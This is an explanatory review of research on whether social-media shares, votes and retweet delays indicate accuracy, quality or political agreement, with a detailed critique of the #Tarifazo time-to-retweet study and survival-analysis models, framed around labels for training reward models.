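The positions lie on a left-right scale, and α is the weight that users give to cognitive congruence. Because the distance is squared, appeal falls faster as an outlet gets further away. For example, if α is 0.2, a user will share an outlet three units away only about a fifth as often as an equally reputable outlet one unit away. "Attention" means interest in an issue and accounts for users who share many links of every kind. Reputation accounts for outlets that people share across the political spectrum.

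The team applied the model to retweets about three disputes: Donald Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, Jair Bolsonaro's election campaign in Brazil, and the disappearance of the activist Santiago Maldonado in Argentina. Each dataset held between 2 million and 5.3 million retweets, and the team kept the 24 outlets that users linked to most. Congruence mattered least to users in the political centre and more to those toward the extremes. Its weight was about four times that in typical election surveys, where the same kind of model describes how people choose candidates. Demand for reputation differed little between left and right in the Brazilian and Argentine data.

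These results show that agreement and broad appeal can both add to a share count, but the results are a weak basis for measuring quality. The model's estimates of reputation come from sharing and are never compared with an outside rating, so an outlet that publishes more stories or has more followers could seem more reputable. Users' positions are also estimated, from who retweets whom, so some of the link between position and sharing is built in. The team recognises that readers may consider an outlet reputable because they agree with it.

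In the 2021 version of their paper, Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura describe another problem that affects any count of shares or votes. When the people who care most about ideology are also the most interested in an issue, their preferences are overrepresented in the data. Suppose 100 partisans share ten articles each about an election, while 500 moderates share one each. The partisans are a sixth of the users but produce two-thirds of the shares, so a label based on those shares mostly reflects their preferences.

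### Do people share what is true?

An outlet's reputation is at best indirect evidence that a particular story is accurate. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) instead used individual headlines that were either true or false. Whether a headline was true had a large effect on whether people judged it accurate, but little effect on whether they said they would share it. The researchers concluded that sharing something doesn't necessarily mean believing it, which counts against the idea that shares are mostly sincere judgements of truth.

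Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 experiments that their group had run with 26,863 people between 2017 and 2020. Participants said how likely they were to share each headline, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Some participants first received an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to think about whether news is true. In the most common version, they rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline. The averages were:

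| Condition | True headlines | False headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.396 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| After an accuracy prompt | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.095 |

If we treat these averages as probabilities, and equal numbers of people see one true headline and one false one, the true headline would get about 54% of the shares without a prompt and about 57% with a prompt. Shares therefore contain some information about accuracy, but very little for headlines like these. A reward model trained on shares would mostly learn what else makes people share a headline.

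How large the prompt's effect seems depends on how one reports it. Pennycook and Rand estimate that it widened the difference between intentions to share true and false headlines by 72%, but the difference was tiny to begin with. Intentions to share false headlines fell by 10%. Their group had earlier reported a larger relative effect for news about Covid-19 in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, where a single prompt nearly tripled the difference.

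Other research groups have replicated the effect but questioned whether it fades quickly, whether it depends on people's politics or attentiveness, and whether it works by reducing false shares or increasing true ones. In the pooled data, almost all of the change came from people sharing fewer false headlines. The effect didn't fade significantly over successive headlines, and political ideology made no consistent difference. It was larger among attentive people, and smaller in the more representative samples than among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online job market. All 20 experiments came from the same group, so they don't settle the dispute, but the group included its unpublished experiments and analysed them all in the same way, which reduces the risk that it picked favourable results.

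The prompts also help explain why people share false headlines. They may forget to think about accuracy, or they may know that a headline is false and share it anyway. As *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out, a prompt should not affect people who already know, so its effect supports the first explanation. But intentions to share false headlines fell by only about a tenth after the prompt. People may have believed some of those headlines, or a brief prompt may have been too weak to make them consider accuracy.

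Some evidence suggests that belief affects sharing more once people have considered whether a claim is true. In a 2026 study of Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, participants judged claims and said whether they would share them. They were more willing to share a false claim when they had misjudged it. Judging the claims may have made them more careful, so the result may not apply to someone scrolling through a feed.

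### What people say they want

Considered preferences are closer than accuracy to what many developers want from a label, because an accurate reply can still be useless. Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users for such preferences in a February 2023 experiment. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated both sets in a random order without having to engage with any of the tweets. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 sessions.

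For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated Twitter's selection slightly higher than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Of the political tweets in Twitter's selection, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

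So a ranking built on engagement was hardly better than showing the latest tweets, and for politics it was worse. The experiment tested Twitter's whole ranking, which gave weight to replies as well as likes, so it doesn't show that people would rather not see tweets with many likes.

The researchers then ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty the user had rated. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side. Users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents stayed about as common.

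Asking people what they want can therefore remove some ragebait without removing the preference for agreement. A developer who replaced likes with survey answers would still collect labels that depend on readers' politics. In this experiment, 16% of the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed came from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological feed.

The result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of them, so there may have been few polite posts from opponents to keep. Milli and colleagues also tried using hostility only to break ties between tweets that a user rated equally. This satisfied users' stated preferences just as well, with much less divisive content and without narrowing the range of views.

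*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) suggests that people choose differently when they think about what a good feed should contain. The participants were American social-media users aged 18 to 24. They spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and could interact with them as usual. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers measured quality by source reliability, based mainly on ratings by NewsGuard, a company that scores news publishers.

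Participants gave significantly more coins to the reliable sources but didn't engage with them any more than with the unreliable ones. The final sample had only 20 people, and the researchers picked them for showing a gap between what they wanted and what they did, so the study can't show how common that gap is. Of the 38 people who were otherwise eligible, 34 had the gap, but the test was easy to meet. A person only had to engage with a low-quality post after giving that kind of post one coin or none, and an even split would have been just 1.25 coins per post.

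In interviews, the 20 participants then built a feed for one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a young conservative. The sources near the top of these feeds were more reliable than those in a feed ranked by total engagement. The feeds also stayed about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked one, unlike those in the Twitter experiment. This could be because Milli and colleagues asked users what they themselves wanted to see, while Kim and colleagues asked people to design a feed for somebody else and name the values behind it. Many named balance. People may support balance in principle and still prefer posts they agree with in their own feeds.

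### When votes are most reliable

Equal exposure has the most evidence behind it. Both the Music Lab and Stoddard's study show how much position and visible counts can distort popularity, and both define quality as what people choose without them. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random ordering gave the least biased ratings, while ordering by popularity gave inconsistent ones. However, random ordering makes people look at a lot of dull posts. Platforms could at least hide scores until after a user votes. Glenski and Weninger also describe a comparison by Wu and Huberman, in which ratings followed regular patterns on a platform that did this. Where earlier ratings were visible, opinions were either neutral or formed a polarised consensus.

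Votes should be more informative when answers can be checked, because each voter is then more likely to be right. Someone who copies a few lines of code from a reply can run them and see whether they work, but a reader can't test a prediction about next year's economy. This is a reason to expect votes on Stack Exchange's programming questions to be more informative than votes in a Reddit argument. But checkable answers only help if people check them. The participants in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments could often tell true headlines from false ones, but their sharing hardly reflected this.

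The case for expert voters is plausible but has less direct support. Hacker News has a technical audience and the highest correlation in Stoddard's data, but r/todayilearned, a general-interest forum, comes close, and the study didn't measure anyone's expertise. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, two participants who wanted to build trustworthy feeds but knew little about American news outlets ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement-based ranking would. A proper test would have experts and non-experts vote on the same answers, in random order and with hidden scores, and then compare both sets of votes with independently checked answers.

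## Can the time before a retweet reveal agreement?

The time before a retweet can't reveal agreement on its own. In laboratory experiments, people respond a little faster to some statements when they agree with them, but a retweet often comes many minutes after the original post, and the delay depends on many things besides agreement. Every retweet has a timestamp, so a reliable link between delay and agreement would let developers estimate how much of a post's popularity came from agreement without asking anyone what they believe.

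Aruguete and Calvo (2018), in *Time to #Protest*, propose using the time before a retweet as a sign of agreement. They treat it as a stand-in for response latency, the time a person takes to react to something in an experiment. They expect users to retweet a post quickly if it fits their beliefs, and slowly or not at all if it conflicts with them.

### Response times in the laboratory

The political research behind this idea deals with reactions that take a fraction of a second. Lodge and Taber (2005), in *The Automaticity of Affect for Political Leaders, Groups, and Issues*, tested the "hot cognition" hypothesis that people attach feelings to every political figure, group or issue they have evaluated, and that those feelings return automatically. Scientific American's *Political Bias Proved* describes the procedure. Students at Stony Brook University saw a politician's name or a phrase such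 as "death penalty" for 200 milliseconds, then pressed a key to judge whether another word was positive or negative. Most students reacted faster when the two matched in feeling, as when a supporter of George W. Bush judged a pleasant word after seeing "Bush".

Gilead, Sela and Maril came closer to measuring agreement with a whole statement in *That's My Truth*. Participants judged as quickly as they could whether sentences expressing opinions were grammatical, and later rated how much they agreed with each one. According to The Psychologist, they recognised a grammatical sentence faster when they agreed with the opinion, even though agreement was irrelevant to the task. Agreement made no difference to their speed on ungrammatical sentences.

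This is good evidence that agreement can speed up a response. But the researchers had three things that Twitter's data lack: the exact time each sentence appeared, a required answer to every item, and a separate rating of agreement.

Response times can also mean several things. Guan, Liang and Zhu (2021), in *Predicting reposting latency of news content in social media*, summarise the most common interpretations from a 1990 guide by the psychologist Russell Fazio: how fast someone processes information, how strongly ideas are associated in memory, and whether a judgement forms spontaneously. Aruguete and Calvo cite Bharucha and Stoeckig (1986), who found in *Reaction Time and Musical Expectancy* that people identified a major chord faster after a harmonically related chord. That effect comes from expectation, not from agreement with a belief.

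### The #Tarifazo tweets

In 2016, Argentina's government under President Mauricio Macri raised public utility rates by 400%, which set off protests against the *tarifazo*, or "great rate hike". Aruguete and Calvo collected tweets containing the string "tarifa" (rate), a term both sides used, from the days around two demonstrations and a Supreme Court injunction. They gathered 606,248 posts, about 72% of them retweets, by 114,616 users. For the analysis, they kept 53,454 accounts that had taken part more than once and belonged to the main connected network.

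An algorithm then sorted the accounts into communities by who retweeted whom. It found an opposition community of 23,905 accounts and a pro-government community of 10,133, and placed the remaining accounts in much smaller groups. Users mostly retweeted their own side, which accounted for 96.4% of retweets by opposition users and 90.3% of those by pro-government users.

Aruguete and Calvo wanted to find out which messages met resistance among political allies, so they fitted separate models to the two communities, using only retweets within each one. This left out the 7,803 retweets between the communities, which could have provided a simple check. If delay measures dissonance, people should take longer to retweet an opponent than an ally, at least when they retweet without mockery.

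The researchers measured the time from the original post to each retweet because the data don't show when a user saw the post. They removed delays above 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, and also tried other limits. The median delay among the remaining retweets was 1,599 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A quarter came within six minutes, but a long tail of late retweets raised the mean to 63 minutes. The data don't include people who saw the post but never retweeted it.

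### How the Cox model works

To relate these delays to the content of the tweets, the researchers used the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for analysing waiting times. With one characteristic, it reads:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Suppose x is 1 when a tweet contains the word "corruption" and 0 when it doesn't. The hazard rate of a retweet t seconds after the original post is h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(βx). For a tweet without the word, the hazard is the baseline, h₀(t), because e⁰ is 1. For a tweet with the word, it is h₀(t) × e^β. Dividing the second hazard by the first leaves e^β, the hazard ratio. Statisticians call the hazards proportional because this ratio is the same at every moment.

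The full model adds more characteristics to the exponent, such as the outlet a tweet links to and the number of followers the tweet's author has. Each has its own coefficient, which describes its association with the hazard when the other characteristics stay the same.

The method estimates β from the order in which retweets happen. Each time a retweet occurs, it compares that retweet with all those that have yet to occur. The probability that retweet i comes next is:

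P(i is next) = e^(βxᵢ) / sum of e^(βxⱼ) over all retweets still to come

The fitted β makes the observed order as probable as possible. Because the baseline cancels here too, researchers don't have to assume how interest in a tweet fades over time. If only two retweets remain, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with βx as the score.

In the pro-government community, the coefficient for variations of the word "corruption" was −0.359. Since e^−0.359 is about 0.70, tweets with the word had a retweet rate, or hazard, about 30% lower at any given moment. The paper describes this as a time-to-retweet about 30% slower. If the hazard is constant, the mean wait is 1 divided by the hazard, so the wait is 1/0.70 times as long, which is about 43% longer, not 30%.

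| Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Change in retweet rate | Change in mean wait, if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | −63% | +172% |
| −0.359 | 0.70 | −30% | +43% |
| 0 | 1 | none | none |
| 1 | 2.72 | +172% | −63% |

The paper also wrongly describes a coefficient of 1 as a 270% increase in time-to-retweet. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the hazard by 2.72, a 172% increase, so retweets come sooner.

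The 43% is only an illustration, because the hazard of a retweet isn't constant. Retweeting was fastest soon after a post appeared and then slowed. As a result, the mean delay was 2.4 times the median, whereas a constant hazard would make it about 1.4 times. Two other ways to express the word's effect don't depend on how the hazard changes over time. By the time half of the retweets without the word have happened, the model predicts that 38% of otherwise similar retweets with the word will have happened. If we pick one retweet of each kind at random, the one with "corruption" comes first about 41% of the time. So even if the word's effect came entirely from dissonance, the delay of a single retweet would reveal very little about the person who made it.

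### What went with faster and slower retweets

Aruguete and Calvo included links to popular outlets and 118 keywords that newspapers had used in arguing about the rate rise. Some of the clearest results were:

| | Pro-government users | Opposition users |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets with faster retweets | Perfil, TN, La Nación, Clarín | Ámbito Financiero, Mundo Empresarial, La Izquierda Diario |
| Words with faster retweets | rationality, markets, care, savings | excesses, sovereign, gift, Clarín, Cristina, truth |
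| Words with slower retweets | crisis, adjustment, poverty, corruption | price, poverty, damage, doubt, corruption |

Many of these results fit the politics of the two camps. The government defended the new rates as responsible economic management, while opposition media called them a "gift" to big business. "Cristina" refers to former president Cristina Kirchner, whom many in the opposition supported. With 118 keywords, though, about six per camp would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, so an overall pattern is more convincing than any single word.

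Links to Página/12, a newspaper that opposed the government, didn't fit the pattern, because in the model they had almost no effect on how quickly opposition users retweeted. In a companion paper in Spanish, *#Tarifazo. Medios tradicionales y fusión de agenda en redes sociales* (2018), Calvo and Aruguete found that retweets of these links were even slower than average in both camps. Links to La Nación, a pro-government newspaper, did fit, with government supporters retweeting them faster and opposition users more slowly.

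Users also retweeted sooner when the author had more followers compared with them. Each additional unit in the ratio of the author's followers to the retweeter's followers raised the hazard of retweeting by 59% among opposition users and by 248% among pro-government users. Users with many followers took longer to retweet others.

People may retweet a prominent account faster because they trust it, but exposure could also explain the difference. Most people can see an obscure user's post only after someone else has passed it on, and the delay before they retweet it includes the time this takes. A developer who treated fast retweets as agreement might mistake a prominent account's reach for agreement with its posts.

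Aruguete and Calvo also mapped the network and found that users farther from the opposing camp retweeted faster. They took this as evidence that delay is a fair measure of congruence. But a user's place on the map also depends on retweets, so the two measures aren't independent. The companion paper calls these fast users "soldiers", ready to retweet their side's leading accounts regardless of content. A fast retweet from such a user shows loyalty to the author and is only weak evidence of agreement with that particular post.

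### Why did "corruption" slow down the government's supporters?

The government argued that corruption and mismanagement under the previous administration had ruined the country's infrastructure and made higher rates necessary. Aruguete and Calvo therefore expected the word "corruption" to speed up retweets among government supporters and slow them down among the opposition. Instead, the word was associated with slower retweets in both camps. Among government supporters, the effect was larger when the tweet's author had a wider reach.

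The researchers conclude that the message caused dissonance among the people it should have energised. Corruption had been an issue in the presidential race only months earlier, but the issue did not help the government in this dispute.

Polling makes this plausible. Only 15% of Macri's voters had a negative view of the administration, but almost 45% opposed the rate rise. A Macri voter who received a much higher gas bill might well hesitate over a post that blamed it on the previous government.

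But the paper reports almost the same slowdown for government supporters (29.8%) and the opposition (30.8%), which is hard to explain by dissonance. In Barrie and colleagues' mock network, the evidence for agreement was a difference between left and right. By that standard, the result for "corruption" shows almost no sign of political agreement, while the result for La Nación shows some.

Posts about corruption may have spread more slowly for reasons unrelated to the reader's politics. For example, they may have linked to longer articles or seemed less urgent than news of a demonstration that evening. They may also have troubled each camp for a different reason. The models covered only retweets of political allies, so the two camps weren't reacting to the same posts, and a keyword doesn't show who is accusing whom. In an opposition tweet, "corruption" could refer to Macri's own government.

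The effect also seems too large for hesitation to be its main cause. Assuming a constant hazard, it would lengthen a typical 27-minute delay by about 11 minutes, whereas the laboratory effects of congruence appear in reactions lasting less than a second. Few people would spend an extra 11 minutes deciding whether to share a tweet. Agreement could still affect the delay in other ways, for instance if committed supporters check Twitter more often, but the delay would then reflect their general enthusiasm more than their opinion of the post.

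### Measuring belief separately

The main weakness is that the Twitter data contain no measure of belief apart from retweeting. Aruguete and Calvo infer dissonance from a slow retweet, and then use dissonance to explain why the retweet was slow. When "corruption" slowed retweets among government supporters, they read this as dissonance. They would have read faster retweets as congruence, so neither result could have counted against the measure.

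The researchers' predictions about friendly outlets come closer to a real test, because they could have failed, and most succeeded. But the researchers also inferred each user's camp from retweets, so these results mainly show that people quickly share the kind of content their usual retweeting partners share. The polling figures measure opinion directly, but only for voters as a group, so they can't show what the owner of a particular account believed.

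Calvo and Aruguete recognised that readers might doubt the link between agreement and the time before a retweet, so they ran a survey experiment to test it. They first explain the idea with an imaginary user, Juan Tuitero, who sees three posts. The first is from his favourite politician and expresses a view Juan shares, so he retweets it at once. The second is from the same politician, but Juan isn't sure he agrees and hesitates before retweeting it. The third is from an opponent, and Juan detests it and ignores it immediately.

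In this example, a quick decision suggests an easy one, whether to share or to ignore. The second post causes the most conflict because Juan likes its author but doubts its content. A long delay before a retweet may therefore indicate mixed feelings. People don't retweet the posts they reject most firmly, so those posts have no delay to measure.

The survey took place in August 2017, the week before national elections in Argentina. The researchers showed 700 people a tweet from the #Tarifazo data, posted by an account that used the journalist Jorge Lanata's name but wasn't run by him. The account was popular with government supporters. Respondents could like, retweet, reply to or ignore the tweet, and the survey recorded how long they took. They also placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), which gave the researchers a measure of political views that didn't depend on retweets.

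Right-wing respondents were much more likely to like the tweet, and people who responded quickly were also more likely to like it. Left-wing respondents were much more likely to ignore it, especially when they responded quickly. These results support the idea that people decide faster when a post clearly fits or conflicts with their politics.

The experiment gives the best support for the method, but it tests only part of what the Twitter analysis assumes. The paper presents results for a single tweet, and it analyses decisions to like or ignore it, but not to retweet it. Ideology is also only a rough guide to agreement. In 2016 polling, nearly half of Macri's voters opposed the policy that this account's followers were defending. A stronger experiment would show people many tweets and later ask how much they agreed with each, as Gilead and colleagues did with sentences.

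### The same delay as a measure of enthusiasm

Calvo and Aruguete used the delay again in *Winning! Election returns and engagement in social media* (2023), written with Tiago Ventura and Silvio Waisbord, but interpreted it differently. They treat a short time-to-retweet as a sign of engagement and attribute it to enthusiasm among the winners of an election. They studied election nights in the United Kingdom (2019), Argentina (2019), Brazil (2018) and the United States (2016), with roughly 5 to 7 million tweets from each.

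Their design compares retweets just before and just after the moment when the result became clear, such as when news broke that Hillary Clinton had called Donald Trump to concede. They used the logarithm of the delay, so raising e to the power of their estimates shows how long winners typically took compared with losers:

| Election | Winners' delay as a share of losers', just before the result | Just after the result |
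|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2019 | 63% | 15% |
| Argentina, 2019 | 63% | 27% |
| Brazil, 2018 | 47% | 23% |
| United States, 2016 | 14% | 12% |

In the United States, most of the gap had opened before the concession, because voters had been watching state results come in for hours. In the UK, the gap widened suddenly. The law there bans forecasts of the result during voting, and an exit poll then gives a quick answer.

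People's political beliefs can hardly have changed so much in a few minutes. Their mood and their interest in the event changed, and perhaps their wish to stay online did too. The posts also changed, because winners began to celebrate, and a supporter may find a victory message especially agreeable. The data can't separate these explanations, but they show that delays can change several-fold while users' political views stay the same, so it is risky to treat delays as a measure of those views.

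This study also lacks an independent measure of belief. Calvo and colleagues again sorted users into camps by their retweets, then inspected the leading accounts and most popular tweets to decide which camp supported which candidate. They checked that other algorithms gave similar groups, but couldn't verify each of the roughly 250,000 accounts in a typical network.

### Topic, wording and inclination

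Guan and colleagues studied how quickly people retweet news in general. They collected 93,628 retweets by 2,386 users, starting from a random sample of Twitter accounts, and found a median delay of 32.5 minutes, close to the figure for #Tarifazo. Users were faster to retweet messages that resembled their own earlier tweets, which the researchers suggest helps explain selective exposure. But they measured resemblance by comparing words, and a message can share words with a person's tweets without matching that person's opinions. For example, a supporter and an opponent of the rate rise would both tweet about rates.

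Delays also varied by topic. Economic news took the longest to be retweeted, an average of 140 minutes longer than health news. If people are slower to share economic news whatever their politics, this could help explain why "poverty" was associated with slower retweets in both Argentine camps. The whole model, which included stable differences between users and measures of their habits and the content of their feeds, explained only 18.5% of the variation in delays.

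Clear writing may speed up sharing too. In *Cognitive fluency and the spread of news on social media*, Luna and Dale analysed more than 100,000 stories that major outlets published in 2017. Stories with headlines that were easier to read and understand spread at a higher rate on Twitter. Readability is arguably part of a post's quality, so a developer who discounted fast retweets as mere agreement could penalise good writing.

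Researchers can still use delays for prediction. *Modeling the time to share fake and real news* (Doe, Knezevic and colleagues, 2023) uses survival analysis, the family of methods that includes the Cox model, to predict when a user will share a news item after someone they follow has shared it. Such a prediction can be accurate even if nobody knows whether the delay came from doubt, lack of interest or time away from the platform.

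To find out why someone decided quickly, researchers need a model of the decision itself. Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues (2024) applied one, the drift-diffusion model, to existing behavioural data on online sharing. It treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence that ends when the total reaches one of two limits, here "share" or "don't share". When the noise is small, the time is roughly:

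decision time ≈ distance from the starting point to the limit / speed at which evidence builds up

The time before a retweet doesn't show on its own why someone shared a post. Someone who needs 6 units of evidence and gains 3 per second decides in two seconds, as does someone who needs 2 units and gains 1 per second. The first person may find the post very convincing, while the second may have been inclined to share it from the start or may need little evidence to share anything. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues found that participants had a stronger instinctive inclination to share misleading news, so a quick share doesn't necessarily mean that someone considered a claim and judged it true. To tell these cases apart, researchers must combine the times with a record of what people chose, including the posts they decided not to share.

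## What must a timing model know before delay can be read as agreement?

Before reading delay as agreement, researchers need to know when each user saw the post and which users saw it without sharing it. They also need a separate measure of what those users believed. Public retweet data contain none of this, and the best-known models of retweeting rely on assumptions instead.

### Time to see a post and time to decide

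The delay in the #Tarifazo study, counted from the original post, has two parts:

observed delay = time until the user sees the post + time the user takes to decide

Agreement might shorten the time a user takes to decide to retweet a post, but the time until the user sees the post depends mostly on other things, such as how often the user logs in. Suppose Ana opens Twitter every ten minutes and Ben opens it every four hours, and both take 20 seconds to decide to retweet a post. If posts arrive at random moments between visits, Ana sees them after five minutes on average and Ben after two hours. Ben's average delay is then more than 20 times Ana's, although they agree with the posts equally. If Ana began to doubt the posts and took twice as long to decide, her delay would grow by only 20 seconds.

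In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) measured how views build up by repeatedly recording the view counts of thousands of random tweets in January 2023. Views came fastest 72 seconds after posting, on average, but the median tweet took 79.5 minutes to collect half of its first day's views. The median retweet delay in the #Tarifazo data was only 27 minutes, so differences in when people saw the tweets could easily be as large as the delays. Most of the random tweets had very few views, though, and popular political tweets may spread differently.

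Feed ranking also changes when people see a post. If a platform moves a post from the top of Ben's feed to fiftieth place, he will see it later or not at all. Rankings like the one Pisani and colleagues modelled can show people agreeable posts sooner, so a short delay partly reflects the platform's prediction of what a user will like. Position affects attention too. In a pilot study with 876 people on *Yourfeed* (2022), a mock feed for research, participants spent the most time on the top post and the least on the bottom one.

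An author's reach matters because some posts can't get to a user until someone else shares them. In *Cascades*, Rotabi, Kamath and colleagues (2017) studied Twitter's internal logs from 16 days in the summer of 2016 and found that 32% of the tweets in users' home timelines came from authors those users didn't follow.

Delays differ between events too. *Exploratory Analysis of Covid-19 Tweets using Topic Modeling, UMAP, and DiGraphs* (Ordun, Purushotham and Raff, 2020) reports a median retweet delay of 2.87 hours in a sample of tweets about the pandemic. This is about six times the #Tarifazo median, although the #Tarifazo figure leaves out delays above five and a half hours. The difference doesn't show that people agreed less with the pandemic tweets.

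### People who saw the post and didn't share it

Suppose 10,000 people see each of two posts. The first gets 200 shares, or 2% of its viewers, and the second gets 10, or 0.1%. Sharing delays have the same distribution for both posts, with half of the shares coming within 20 minutes of exposure.

A dataset containing only retweets has 200 delays for the first post and 10 for the second, with the same distribution, so a model of delay alone can't distinguish the two posts. A Cox model would give a hazard ratio of about 1, because it compares each retweet only with the retweets still to come. The larger number of retweets makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change it. If the data included all 20,000 viewings, the hazard of sharing the first post would be about 20 times that of sharing the second at every moment.

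Leaving out non-sharers can even reverse the result. Suppose a party's committed supporters take 10 minutes on average to share a post, and its moderate supporters take 40. A post that appeals to both groups gets 100 shares from each, so its mean delay is 25 minutes. A harsher post gets 100 shares from the committed supporters and none from the moderates, who dislike it, so its mean delay is 10 minutes. A model based on delay alone would infer more agreement with the harsher post. Likewise, the slow retweets of #Tarifazo posts about corruption could mean that the posts made people hesitate, or that they attracted less committed users who rarely share anything.

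The missing group is usually large. In *Who Will Retweet This?*, Lee, Mahmud and colleagues (2014) asked 3,761 strangers on Twitter to retweet a news story and recorded who didn't. Of the 1,902 people who received local news about public safety, 52 retweeted it. Of the 1,859 who received news about bird flu, 155 did. Even after a direct request, a dataset of retweets alone would have left out more than nine in ten of these people.

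### Four repairs and the data they need

The simplest fix is to measure delay from when the post appears on the user's screen, which removes the effects of login habits, ranking and reach. This requires a log of each user's exposures and a definition of exposure. Rotabi and colleagues counted a tweet as seen if it stayed on a phone's screen long enough, which excludes tweets that users scroll past quickly. They note that even this doesn't prove the user saw the tweet.

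The next repair is to keep non-sharers in the data as censored observations. Let S(t) be the probability that a user hasn't shared the post by time t after exposure, and h(t) the hazard of sharing it. Each user then contributes one of two terms to the model:

- a user who shares at time t contributes h(t) × S(t)
- a user who hasn't shared when observation ends at time c contributes S(c)

*Identifying User Survival Types via Clustering of Censored Social Network Data* (2017) warns that ignoring censoring can skew timing estimates. *Modeling Information Propagation with Survival Theory* (2013) keeps people in the data even if information hasn't reached them by the end of the observation period, and gives them an infinite event time. That suits a study of how information spreads, but a study of agreement should include only people who saw the post, since the others had no chance to reject it.

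Ordinary censoring still treats every non-sharer as someone who might share if researchers waited long enough. Many never will. Medical statisticians deal with a similar problem through cure models, which allow for patients who will never relapse. For shares, the formula is:

S(t) = 1 − π + π S₀(t)

Here π is the proportion of viewers who will ever share the post, and S₀(t) is the probability that an eventual sharer hasn't shared it by time t. For the post that 2% of viewers share, with half of those sharers doing so within 20 minutes, S at 20 minutes is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.99. S then falls further and levels off at 0.98.

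The formula separates two ways in which agreement could matter:

log-odds of ever sharing = a + b × agreement

hazard among eventual sharers = h₀(t) × e^(c × agreement)

A dataset of only retweets can at best give an estimate of c. In Barrie and colleagues' mock network, politics strongly affected whether people shared a post, which corresponds to b. If agreement affects only b, the delays contain no information about agreement.

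Cure models need a long enough record to tell slow sharers from people who will never share. If 1% of viewers have shared a post after 20 minutes, they could be everyone who ever will, or only half. In the data from Pfeffer and colleagues, about a third of tweets gained more than 10% in views between the first and third day, so even a full day may be too short. *MCDAN* (2023), which predicts who will spread a post next, more roughly ranks users by how often they have joined past cascades (chains of reshares) and rules out those below a threshold. This identifies people who rarely share anything, but not people who would reject a particular post.

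The last fix treats liking, replying, sharing and scrolling on as competing events. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026), a paper on predicting how long people watch videos, describes competing-risks models as jointly estimating which event happens and when. Joint estimation matters because one event can cut short the time available for another.

Suppose two posts each have a sharing hazard of 0.5% per second, while the hazard of scrolling on is 9.5% per second for the first and 19.5% for the second. If these rates are constant, viewers share the first post 5% of the time, after 10 seconds on average, and the second 2.5% of the time, after 5 seconds. Shares of the second post come sooner because viewers who would have taken longer to share it are more likely to have scrolled away first. A model that uses only delay would again give the wrong ranking, with the second post as more agreeable.

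Real users can like a post and then share it, so a full model would also have to track what they do after their first action.

| Goal | Data needed for each user | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Start the clock at exposure | When the post appeared on screen | The platform, or researchers who run their own feed or a browser extension |
| Include non-sharers | Whether the post appeared, and how long observation lasted | The platform, or researchers with their own exposure log |
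| Allow for people who will never share | The same exposure log, kept until sharing has almost stopped | The platform, or researchers with a long enough study |
| Separate competing events | When the user liked, replied, shared or scrolled on | The platform or a research feed, since public data don't show who scrolled past |
| Link the result to agreement | What the user thinks of the post or its subject | Anyone who asks the user |

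Twitter's public view counts don't solve the problem because they give only a total for each tweet, not who saw it or when. Pisani and colleagues had to estimate views by assuming each user sees a baseline number of posts, plus a fixed number for every retweet they made in the previous month. They also note that platforms have restricted researchers' access to data, and that enforcement of the data-access rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act has been slow.

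### Which existing models could identify agreement?

Lee and colleagues predict waiting times from each user's habits. Their model assumes that a user retweets at a constant average rate, λ, so the probability of a retweet within time t is:

P(retweet within t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

In the timing model, 1/λ is the average delay of the user's earlier retweets. For a user whose average is 180 minutes, the probability of a retweet within 200 minutes is about 67%. A separate model predicts whether the user will retweet at all, so the combined method resembles a cure model.

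Using the waiting-time model to choose whom to ask raised the proportion who retweeted within a time limit from 13.3% to 19.3% for public safety news, and from 13.6% to 14.7% for bird flu. The first gain is based on test data with only 17 retweeters. In a live experiment, the proportion rose only from 18% to 18.5%. The model also can't identify agreement, because it predicts the same delay for a user whatever the message says.

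Another family of models describes whole cascades. In a self-exciting model, each share makes further shares more likely by exposing new people to the post. Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, developed one that needs only the times of the retweets and each retweeter's number of followers. In outline:

rate of new shares at time t = p(t) × sum of nᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

The sum runs over the author and everyone who has shared the post so far. Person i posted or shared it at time tᵢ to nᵢ followers, and φ describes how soon followers react. The "infectiousness", p, is the chance that an exposed user shares the post. If p is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of shares so far divided by the estimated number of people exposed so far. SEISMIC could therefore distinguish the posts shared by 2% and 0.1% of viewers, if follower counts were a good guide to exposure.

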